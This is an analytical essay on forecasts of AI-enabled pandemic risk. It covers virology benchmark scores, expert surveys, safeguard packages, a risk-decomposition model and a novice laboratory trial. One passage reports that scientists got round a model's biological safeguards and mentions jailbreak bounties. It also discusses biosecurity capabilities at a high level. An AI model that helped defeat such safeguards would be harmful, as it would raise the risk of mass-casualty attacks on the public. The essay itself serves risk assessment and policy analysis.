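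Using a team set a higher threshold than using one virologist would have, because virologists specialise and a group can give each question to the member who knows most about it. The best of five teams is still a rough standard, because it depends on who was in those five. The institute also describes the threshold slightly inconsistently, referring to outperforming the top team in its chart but to o3 matching that team in its text. On a strict reading, it might have been debatable in April 2025 whether o3 had met the threshold.

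The institute was less certain that AI had reached a second capability, strong performance on the long-form questions about biological threats, and called this "likely".

Later models' scores have removed any reasonable doubt about the VCT. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI capabilities, lists a score of 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52%, the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested. It was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every human expert who had taken the test.

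These comparisons are with individual experts, not teams, and many of the experts answered only some of the questions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off, so the score shows what the model can answer without the filter. An ordinary user might get less help from it.

### Why the forecasts were so late

The median respondent's forecast was at least five years too late for an event that happened within months of the survey. The superforecasters made the same mistake as the experts, so biologists' unfamiliarity with AI cannot fully explain it. The XPT's superforecasters had also badly underestimated AI progress, more so than the domain experts.

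Rising scores on published biology tests might have warned the respondents. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, plots model scores on several of these tests. In early 2023 most models scored below human experts, but scores then rose quickly and came close to the maximum on most of the tests. Epoch AI singled out the VCT as a test on which models had not yet come that close. Respondents who knew the trend may have expected models to take much longer to master a test of practical and visual knowledge.

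They may also have overestimated the virologists. The threshold depended on human scores as much as on AI scores, and the VCT is very hard for people. Even the version of GPT-5.5 that beat every expert got almost half of the questions wrong. A respondent who expected a top team to answer 80% or 90% correctly would have forecast a late date even with an accurate view of AI progress. The error is therefore good evidence that respondents misjudged how AI compared with experts on this test, but weaker evidence about whether they underestimated AI or overestimated the experts.

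A commenter on the forum post argued that people who work on AI know more about virology than virologists know about AI. The timing forecasts are consistent with the part about virologists, but we can't use them to test the part about people who work on AI because the institute did not survey AI researchers as a separate group.

The low response rate does little to explain the error. People who volunteered for a long survey about AI and biology, some of them recruited through workshops on the subject, had probably followed AI more closely than those who declined. The rest of the field might well have given even later dates.

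Being wrong about timing did more damage to the baseline than to the scenario forecasts. A respondent's baseline is an average of the risk if a model passes the VCT by early 2026 and the risk if none does, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she holds both of the experts' medians and gives a model a 10% chance of passing in time. If *r* is the risk when no model passes, then

0.3% = (0.1 × 1.5%) + (0.9 × *r*)

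and *r* is about 0.17%. She could not have given a model more than a 20% chance of passing, because *r* would then be negative. Her baseline of 0.3% therefore depends on her belief that a model would probably not pass in time. Once one did, her baseline was too low by her own reasoning, although it does not follow that the true risk is now 1.5%. Her scenario forecast is less exposed to this mistake, because the scenario told her to assume that a model had passed. She still had to guess how much further AI would advance between early 2026 and 2028, and if she underestimated that too, her 1.5% would also be too low.

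## What experts expected safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 2025 respondents how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With two packages of safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. This is the most hopeful result in the survey, but the packages were stricter than the safeguards the United States had in late 2026.

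### The two packages

Respondents considered two scenarios, in which AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. One package of safeguards required the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to be proprietary with closed weights, and added protection against jailbreaks. The other assumed that major economies required companies that make DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

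In both scenarios, the two packages together brought the experts' median close to the baseline. In the 50% scenario, that is a fall from at least 1,250 expected deaths a year to at least 400. The superforecasters also thought safeguards could cancel most of the increase. The institute's chief executive later wrote, in a forum discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that superforecasters and specialists had been "relatively aligned" on this subject so far. Their agreement suggests that the forecasts do not depend much on training in biology. It is weaker evidence about whether AI safeguards would work, because the institute recruited neither group mainly for its knowledge of AI security.

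The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% from the influenza scenario, not with the 1.5% that experts gave for a model matching top virologists, although the Forecasting Research Institute's abstract gives 1.5% and 0.4% a few sentences apart. The 0.4% covers every human-caused epidemic of that size, including those in which AI plays no part, but TIME, which reported the study first, called it the risk of "an AI-enabled pandemic". In its list of key findings, the institute also shortens the first package to "anti-jailbreaking measures" and omits the requirement for closed weights, which makes it seem that the experts asked much less of AI companies and governments than they did.

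A later survey gives some support to the starting figure of 1.25%. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a future laboratory trial in which half of the novices completed three core tasks. On that assumption, the median forecast for 2028 was 1.3%. Williams worked on both surveys, so the later one is not an independent check. The tasks were also easier than making influenza. In the real trial, which used models from mid-2025, far fewer than half of the novices completed the tasks.

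The institute's scenario is also ambiguous about whether non-experts have already received AI's help. If they have, and half can now make the virus, refusals introduced afterwards cannot remove that skill. Respondents could instead read the 50% as the share who would succeed with an unrestricted model, in which case safeguards would stop most non-experts from getting the help. Because the forecasts fell so far, most respondents probably took the second reading or attributed the drop mainly to screening.

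### How much of the added risk the packages remove

AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline in the 50% scenario, and the two packages remove 0.85 of them, or about 89%. This percentage is only a rough guide, because each of the three medians may come from a different person. Three imaginary respondents show how far off it can be:

| Respondent | Baseline | AI enables half of non-experts | With both packages | Share of added risk removed |
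|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 74% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 5% | 4% | 25% |

The medians of the first three columns are 0.3%, 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the survey, so the same calculation gives 89%. But the typical respondent in this example expects the packages to remove 74% of the added risk. Averaging the forecasts instead of taking medians gives a reduction of only 38%, because C is the most worried of the three and expects the least from safeguards. The real answers may look nothing like these. But the medians alone don't rule out a worried minority like C, whose view would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to rely on safeguards.

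The calculation also assumes that the packages do not change the original 0.3% risk. Screening applies to every customer, including those who have never used a chatbot, so it should lower that part of the risk too. If it cut the 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4%, and the packages would have removed about 79% of the risk AI added. Accidents limit this effect, since neither package does much to prevent a leak from a legitimate laboratory with properly screened orders.

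A combined figure doesn't show how much each package contributes. If the two acted independently and were equally effective, each alone would remove about 68% of the added risk and leave the total at about 0.6%. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. Righetti lists help with evading existing defences, including synthesis screening, among the AI capabilities to watch for, and a model that withholds such help makes screening more effective. The packages also overlap, because the model may have refused some of the attackers that a supplier turns away.

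The split matters because a government may adopt one package without the other. If screening became compulsory while frontier models stayed open, the experts' figures are consistent with a risk anywhere between 0.4% and 1.25%, assuming only that safeguards never increase the risk.

The 1.25% forecast was for a world that already had some safeguards. When the respondents answered, in the winter of 2024–25, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and some gene-synthesis companies had been screening orders voluntarily for years. Respondents who knew this would have allowed for it in the 1.25%, so the fall to 0.4% is the effect the experts expected from safeguards that went well beyond the practice of the time.

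As with any conditional forecast, some of the fall may also come from factors the institute didn't mention. If the major economies had all passed screening laws, they would probably also take biological risk seriously in other ways, with better disease surveillance and more attentive police. They might also have passed the laws after a frightening incident, which would push the forecast up.

### Closed weights and jailbreaks in practice

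The institute told respondents to assume that governments would require frontier models to be closed, so they did not have to predict whether this would happen. The United States has no such requirement. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the country has no comprehensive federal regime even for securing model weights, which would be a much weaker requirement than a ban on publishing them.

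Open models have kept improving. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt one in private, outside any regulation. It adds that frontier models are much more likely to have the computing power to create something novel. That is a fair point about new pathogens, but it matters less here because the scenario concerns influenza, which biologists already know how to make.

The protection from closed weights would depend on how long open models take to catch up. Suppose a closed model had reached the influenza threshold in early 2026, when the institute set its test-score scenarios, and open models were a year behind. Anyone could then download an equally capable model from early 2027, including all of 2028. Open models would have to trail by nearly three years to keep that ability from the public until the end of the forecast period. With any shorter lag, the leading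 companies' voluntary secrecy would give society valuable time to prepare, but it would not be the permanent restriction that the respondents were judging.

The lag also depends on decisions in several countries. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review based partly on expert interviews, found that Chinese models had become increasingly competitive and that US export controls had done little to slow AI development abroad. A US rule requiring closed weights would not bind developers abroad, though commercial motives might lead some of them to close their weights anyway. Alibaba, a major Chinese publisher of open models, may be moving to closed releases to make more money, but it could return to open releases if those became more profitable.

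The package also does not cover specialised biological tools, such as programs for designing proteins. Teran describes an active open-source community around them, and coding agents now make them easier to use. Respondents who thought mainly about chatbots may have left these tools out of their forecasts.

The institute's wording on jailbreaks was vague. Respondents had to assume that jailbreaking safeguards "were instituted" and decide for themselves how well these would work. Someone who pictured a nearly unbreakable filter would give a much lower forecast than someone who pictured the filters of early 2025. The question required more knowledge of AI than of biology, and the same respondents had predicted that AI's progress in virology would come at least five years later than it did.

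Recent experience favours the more cautious view. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got round its models' biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain parts of the world. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, which suggests that the company thinks one may exist. Teran reports that when SecureBio evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was unsure how well the model's safeguards would withstand attempts to get past them.

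None of this shows how often a novice with bad intentions would succeed. Scientists can phrase a request in professional terms and recognise a useful partial answer, so their success may be a poor guide to how the non-experts in the institute's scenario would do. A safeguard that stopped nine out of ten of those non-experts would still lower the risk considerably, even if specialists regularly defeated it.

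Companies might also loosen their safeguards. Teran's interviewees said that current safeguards often get in the way of legitimate research, so scientists who pay for these models have a reason to ask companies to relax them. The Belfer Center warns that company safety policies follow no common standard and could be weakened by competitive pressure.

### Screening in practice

Screening is closer to what the respondents assumed. It began in the United States as a private initiative, with companies developing screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The federal government later attached conditions to its research money. Rules from April 2024 governed where recipients of federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make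 it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. In May 2025, three months after the survey closed, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace those rules.

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came on 5 November 2026. It requires everyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still has to develop the standards and tests for suppliers.

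Universities buy a great deal of synthetic DNA, so a supplier that wants their business has a strong reason to become certified under this policy, and would then presumably screen its other customers too. But a supplier can do without that business, and the buyers the policy directly binds are funded researchers, not the non-experts in the institute's scenario. The respondents instead assumed a legal duty on the companies themselves. The Belfer Center makes the same criticism of the US frameworks, which it says improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier.

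A bill now before the Senate would come closer by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in February 2026. In its November review, the Congressional Research Service still treated a screening law as something Congress might consider. Even if the bill passes, it will cover only the United States, while the respondents assumed that all the major economies would act. DNA is easy to ship, so a gap in one large market would weaken the rules in the others.

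The quality of the checks matters as well as their reach. Analysts cited by Teran doubt that comparing orders with known dangerous sequences will be enough as AI tools become able to design new ones, and they recommend research into screening by biological function. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar concern from NIST, but adds that an AI-designed sequence may not work, and that someone would have to make and test it to find out. This weakness matters less for the institute's influenza scenario, because the virus is already known, than for the years after 2028, which the survey did not cover.

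The conditions for the 0.4% forecast have not been met in the United States, because the model package is largely missing and the screening package is partly in place. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the experts' answers imply that the risk would be well above 0.4%, but they are not enough to determine how far below 1.25% it would be.

### What other experts recommend

Other groups of specialists have endorsed much the same measures, usually without estimating their effect. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on an expert meeting where many participants were confident that people could already reduce the risk meaningfully, though they were uncertain about timing and about how an attack might happen. They agreed on the value of layered defences, including model safeguards, controls on access to models and synthesis screening. The case for layers is that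 an attacker has to get past all of them, so each can be imperfect. However, the participants also said that it is hard to measure how much AI improves biological capability. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much of the improvement a safeguard removes.

Screening has the widest public support. In June 2026 a large group published an open letter asking Congress to make it mandatory for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

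The AI executives' signatures are weak evidence that screening is the better of the two packages, since another industry would bear the cost. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are stronger evidence because their own companies would have to do the screening, although a legal duty would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Because only people who agree with an open letter sign it, the letter shows that support is broad, but not what share of specialists would rank screening above closed weights or protection against jailbreaks.

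Several of the experts Teran interviewed thought the field had put too much effort into testing models and too little into deciding how much risk is tolerable. Teran writes that nobody can turn test results into policy without defined tolerances or clear red lines. Turning the institute's forecasts into policy also requires such limits. Even with both packages, the experts' median forecast was 0.1 points above the baseline, which amounts to at least 100 expected deaths a year. It is up to governments and the public to decide whether that is acceptable, and forecasters have no special authority on the question.

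## A risk model reviewed by eleven experts and forecasters

Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a single percentage covering every step from intention to epidemic, so two people who both answered 0.3% may have had quite different reasons. In his report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies the governance of AI, Luca Righetti split the risk into parts, estimated each one and multiplied the results. He put the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at about 0.15%, rising to about 1% if AI gave untrained people substantial help. Eleven reviewers then made their own estimates of the same parts, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with such help.

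### The model in words and numbers

The model leaves out states, groups of more than five, accidents and agents that don't spread between people, so Righetti suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

He divides potential attackers into three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford an attempt. For each group, the yearly chance of an epidemic is

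A × R × L × O × E

- A is the number of people in the group.
- R is the share who make a serious attempt in a given year, meaning at least a month of effort.
- L is the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers' checks and the police.
- E is the chance that a release causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

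The model adds the results for the three groups to get the total risk. It then multiplies this total by a sixth number, the average death toll of such an epidemic, to get expected deaths.

The main AI scenario assumes that there are no new safeguards and that AI has passed two tests. In the first, a randomized controlled trial, AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second trial, a panel appointed by the US national security community rates AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". The table shows Righetti's central values, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them.

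| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| R: yearly attempts per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| E: chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Product: yearly risk | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

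The products add up to 0.16% for the baseline and 1.14% for the AI scenario, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti reports. The differences probably arise because he used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each part from a plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of his results ran from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 12.75% with AI.

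At baseline, about three-quarters of the risk comes from the 150,000 biologists. In the AI scenario, STEM graduates account for 60% of the risk. They outnumber biologists by more than a hundred to one, so even a modest rise in their success rate adds many capable people. Righetti estimates that the number of people who could make a virus and overcome the other obstacles would rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

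Righetti's results tables mislabel O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but he uses it in the calculation as the share who succeed. Reading O as labelled gives almost the same baseline answer, 0.18%, but in the AI scenario it gives 2.7%, far above the figure he reports.

He also gives three different values of O for people without a doctorate: 50% in his discussion, 26% in the results tables and 33% in the summary. Depending on which is right, the central values give 1.1% to 2.0% for the AI scenario. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the model, but larger than the whole baseline risk.

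The headline numbers also look too low for someone who wants a single probability. Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median result of his simulation, whereas multiplying his central values gives about 4,000. His 0.15% and 1.05% appear to be medians too. Someone unsure of the true yearly risk should use the mean, which weights each possible value by its likelihood, and a few high values pull the mean up. If his simulated risks are skewed roughly as products of uncertain quantities usually are, the mean would be more than twice the headline figure in both scenarios.

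### Where the inputs came from

The model's best-supported estimate is the number of people who hold the relevant degrees and could pay for an attempt. Righetti used US degree statistics to estimate this number among working-age people, then scaled it up to the world.

Estimates of laboratory success have much weaker support. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. The only published estimate he found came from twelve experts, who gave novices at most a 5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%. Forecasts from the larger 2025 survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biologists. As a rough check, he used error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, and got about 0.02% for STEM graduates.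 He settled on 1%.

These success rates depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long terrorists had spent preparing past attacks and, as a check, at how quickly people abandon diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in at least a month, about 16% would still be trying after six months and 8% after a year.

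In the survey's forecasts, however, STEM graduates who persist for at least a year account for 63% of their group's successes. AI that helped only the most determined novices would therefore not help most of the people who try. To raise the group's success rate much, AI would have to help people finish the work in three to six months, before they gave up. Righetti calls this a comparatively high threshold.

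He estimated the chance of success outside the laboratory mostly by comparison with other crimes. He took 6% as a lower bound because two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target, and 78% as an upper bound because 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. Databases of attempts to acquire unconventional weapons gave figures closer to 20%. These comparisons rule out very little, and his final values depend mainly on his own judgement.

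Righetti leaves O unchanged in the AI scenario, even though he assumes that AI helps with planning. He reasons that novices who succeed today must be unusually able, and would probably cope well with the other obstacles too. If AI helps less able people through the laboratory stage, their chance at the next stage should be lower, and he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels this out. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the model can't show how much the planning help adds to the risk.

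He published less about the chance that a release causes an epidemic, because the details could help an attacker. The survey's respondents had divided into two groups on a related question, and he gave their answers little weight. He chose an average death toll of 2.5 million based on the record of natural epidemics. Most of the averages he compared are between 1 million and 4.5 million. They depend heavily on epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, which have hardly ever happened, and without those epidemics they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

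### How much of the rise depends on motive

A laboratory trial could measure only part of what changes in the AI scenario. Adding the changes one at a time to the central values gives these totals:

| Assumption added | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success among STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| It also doubles among biologists and rises tenfold among everyone else | 0.69% |
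| People without a doctorate also attempt attacks twice as often | 1.14% |

The first change, the result that the scenario's trial would report, triples the risk. The last is Righetti's assumption that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. If AI made people more capable but no more willing to try, the AI scenario would come to about 0.7%, and nearly half of the total rise would disappear.

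Motive alone doesn't cause half of the rise, because if attempts doubled but skills stayed the same, the baseline would go up by only 0.04 percentage points. Doubling the attempts has a larger effect in the AI scenario because many more of them would succeed. Righetti's tests show the same effect. Raising laboratory success among STEM graduates to 10% leaves the expected toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves it below 33,000, but doing both raises it above 100,000.

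The attempt rate is also the part with the poorest evidence. The case for a low rate is that most terrorists want attention for a cause rather than as many deaths as possible, and that a contagious disease would also kill people on their own side. The case for a higher rate, drawn from Righetti's sources, is that doomsday cults and some other extremists do want mass death, and that a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect. His methods gave annual rates for STEM graduates from far below 0.01 to 0.1 per million, and some survey respondents gave rates as high as 100 per million. He thought some of these answers were unreasonably high and suspected that people had misread the question.

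If the rates apply to everyone in each group, his choice implies that there are already about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide (the number of people multiplied by the attempt rate). A STEM graduate would make one of these roughly every twenty months. The public record contains far fewer. A researcher who built a database for him found only about two comparable cases involving STEM graduates in some thirty years.

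The gap does not prove him wrong, because most attempts would fail early and might never become public. He points to ricin, a plant poison. Public records show about eight US incidents this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists he spoke to believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may be able to check whether something similar is true of epidemic agents.

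In an appendix to the same report, Righetti averages two methods and concludes that a given person has about a one-in-a-billion chance of making a serious attempt in a year. This is one-thirtieth of the rate he uses for STEM graduates in the model, and it falls outside his 90% range for that rate. If the model used the lower rate for everyone without a doctorate, and still doubled it for the AI scenario, the baseline would be 0.12% and the AI figure just under 0.3%. Almost all the risk would then come from trained biologists, and whether AI can teach novices would matter much less.

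The choice between these two rates affects the conclusion more than any other discrepancy in the report. The disagreement is about terrorism, so better tests of AI models won't settle it.

### How the review worked

Righetti ran the review in March and April 2025. He recruited six subject experts from people he could easily reach, but deliberately included some whose published work took different views. The experts included a terrorism researcher, a statistician and a biologist who builds AI systems for science. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended five superforecasters based on their answers to its larger survey, and Righetti didn't know their views beforehand. He advised everyone to spend about five hours on the review and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each.

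The reviewers first gave a quick "flash" estimate of how many people could engineer a virus and how likely an attack was. They then read a draft of his evidence and gave a 5th and 95th percentile for each part and each group. An interactive version of the model multiplied their answers and showed them the result. Finally, they gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result if they thought the model left something out.

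Righetti then shared everyone's results and reasons with the reviewers and let them revise their answers, as in a Delphi panel. He also contacted those whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies.

The instructions allowed reviewers two to four hours for the baseline but only about thirty minutes for both AI scenarios, which addressed the question that prompted the report. The second scenario added AI help in identifying a more dangerous pathogen.

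### What the reviewers concluded

Righetti summarises the reviewers' results as mostly matching his own, if somewhat lower for some outputs. That is a fair description of the baseline, but the experts expected considerably less from AI than he did:

| | Righetti | Six experts (medians) |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack, baseline → AI | 89,000 → 981,000 | 75,000 → 350,000 |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic, baseline → AI | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
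| Expected deaths a year, baseline → AI | 2,000 → 14,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Righetti estimates that AI makes an epidemic seven times as likely and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. The experts' median estimates imply that AI makes an epidemic three times as likely and adds 2,000 deaths. With the superforecasters included, the medians go from 2,000 deaths to 8,000.

The experts' figures are not very consistent with each other. Dividing expected deaths by the chance of an epidemic gives an average toll of 2.5 million per epidemic at baseline but only about 1.2 million with AI, and it is hard to see why AI would make epidemics milder. The mismatch probably arises because each median comes from different people among the six. The 2,000 figure is therefore a weak basis for policy, though it shows that the reviewers did not endorse the 12,000 figure.

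The difference between Righetti's estimate and the experts' could affect companies' decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti argues that his AI scenario meets this definition. He values its 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year. At the same value per death, the experts' 2,000 would come to less than $20 billion, and would only just count as thousands.

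The individual answers varied far more than the medians. In several cases, two reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. Each reviewer had given their range a 90% chance of containing the true value, but at least one of the two ranges must have missed it. Righetti combined the ranges by taking the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles, which hides how far apart the reviewers were. A group range of 0.01% to 1% may leave out several reviewers' estimates.

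Righetti also found that the uncertainty within each group was much larger than the differences between the experts, the superforecasters and himself. The uncertainty grew as the questions covered more of the real world. The reviewers' typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. With only eleven reviewers and ranges this wide, the review can't show whether experts and superforecasters really differ.

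The written comments explain some of the disagreement and confirm that it concerned motive as well as skill. Three reviewers thought that raising the attempt rate in the AI scenario was too speculative. Without that increase, Righetti's central values give 0.7%, close to the reviewers' median of 0.6%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the median expert also expected AI to produce far fewer capable people than he did.

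They also disagreed about who is likely to attack. Four suggested that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to extremism, and two argued the opposite. Righetti assumes that biologists attempt attacks at ten times the rate of STEM graduates, and biologists account for most of his baseline risk. If the four were right and biologists attempted attacks no more often than STEM graduates, his central values would give a baseline of only about 0.05%.

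### Seeing the author's numbers first

Righetti acknowledges that his review was vulnerable to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. His reviewers read his reasoning before giving their estimates, whereas respondents to the larger survey answered without seeing its authors' estimates. He presents this as a trade-off, because the draft that might anchor his reviewers also gave them detailed information.

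The briefing was valuable because few people know the number of STEM graduates in the world, the record of past terrorist plots and the difficulty of laboratory virology. Without it, most reviewers would have guessed at several parts of the model. But reviewers who know little about a part are also the most likely to copy the draft's number for it. The reviewers may have agreed on the number of people, for instance, only because none of them had a reason to change it.

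Anchoring makes the reviewers' agreement with Righetti weaker evidence than their disagreement. A reviewer who ended up near 0.15% may have been persuaded by the evidence or influenced by seeing that number, whereas one who moved well away from it probably had a reason. The lower estimate of how many people AI would make capable therefore deserves more weight than the close match on the baseline. The non-overlapping ranges also show that not everyone stayed near his figures.

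The reviewers gave their flash estimates before reading Righetti's evidence on each part. Comparing these estimates with the final answers would show how far the reviewers moved and whether they moved towards his view, but his account of the results does not make this comparison. The comparison would still not separate anchoring from learning, since a reviewer persuaded by good evidence would move in the same direction.

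The structure of the model may also have influenced the reviewers. They all worked with the same parts and the same three groups, and the software used the same skewed distribution by default. They could depart from the model when they gave an overall estimate at the end, and several did. Righetti takes the small size of most departures as a sign that the model is a good approximation, but the reviewers had just seen the result of multiplying their own answers and could have anchored on it.

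The closeness of his 0.15% to the larger survey's 0.3% doesn't settle the matter either, because he used that survey's forecasts to estimate several parts of his model.

### Whether splitting the risk helps

The main argument for splitting a risk into parts is that people can bring evidence to each one. Nobody has data on epidemics started by lone attackers, but there are data on academic degrees, terrorist plots and natural epidemics. Splitting the risk also shows where people disagree, which they can't see from a single overall percentage. For example, a reviewer who accepts the laboratory figures but rejects the doubled attempt rate can see that this assumption accounts for about 0.45 percentage points.

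The main danger is that multiplying several numbers can give an answer that is much too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about this problem, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose 10 attackers in every 100 are exceptional and have an 80% chance of passing each of two stages, while the other 90 have a 2% chance at each. About 10% of the group would pass each stage, so multiplying the two averages suggests that 1% would pass both. The true figure is more than 6%, because an attacker who passes one stage is probably exceptional and therefore likely to pass the other.

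To avoid this error, each estimate has to cover only the people who have passed the previous stage. Righetti raised his figure for success outside the laboratory for this reason, using judgement rather than a formula. The reviewers found such estimates difficult. One thought that success inside and outside the laboratory were too intertwined to separate, and five of the eleven doubted that O was useful as a separate part. Since nearly half of a well-briefed panel had this doubt, the model would probably be better with the two combined.

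Splitting a risk into parts can also make the estimate too high. A model that includes only one route to an epidemic omits the risk from the others, but slight overestimates of several parts multiply together. If a forecaster mistakenly doubles four parts, their product will be sixteen times too high. One reviewer worried that the process would compound such errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". This is a good reason to ask people for an overall estimate as well as the parts, ideally before they see the product.

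The method seems worth using, more for what it shows about the disagreements than for the final percentage. Righetti's estimates of 0.15% and 1% could each easily be several times too high or too low. But his model shows that the case for worrying about AI and novices depends both on AI getting many more of them through the laboratory work and on enough of them wanting to cause an epidemic. Experiments could test the first condition, but Righetti had found no public study that measured how well non-experts perform laboratory work. Evidence about the second may stay secret or never exist.

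## Forecasts of a laboratory trial compared with its results

In summer 2025, Righetti helped run a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, the kind of experiment his report had found missing. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of the time. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the three main tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict these figures before they could know the results. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group.

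### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants were therefore beginners in the laboratory, but they were not typical members of the public, because 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields.

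The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence, because making a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

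The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, which had already matched the top team of virologists on the VCT. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore tested the help that models could give without these filters, rather than the help available to the public. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the organisers assigned them to groups. Four people in the internet group later admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

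The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt to make a dangerous virus, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did each task separately and produced a virus generally considered simpler to make than influenza. It was harder in others, because they could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member AI companies might welcome a finding that AI gives little help. The Forum had one representative on the advisory board and no authority over the design. The organisers registered their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards. They lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial, but before they knew which group each participant was in. Keeping the original threshold could only have lowered the success rates, so the change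 doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high.

### What the trial found

Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core sequence, as did four of the 77 in the AI group. The table gives the share who succeeded at each task. Most of the figures come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
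|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
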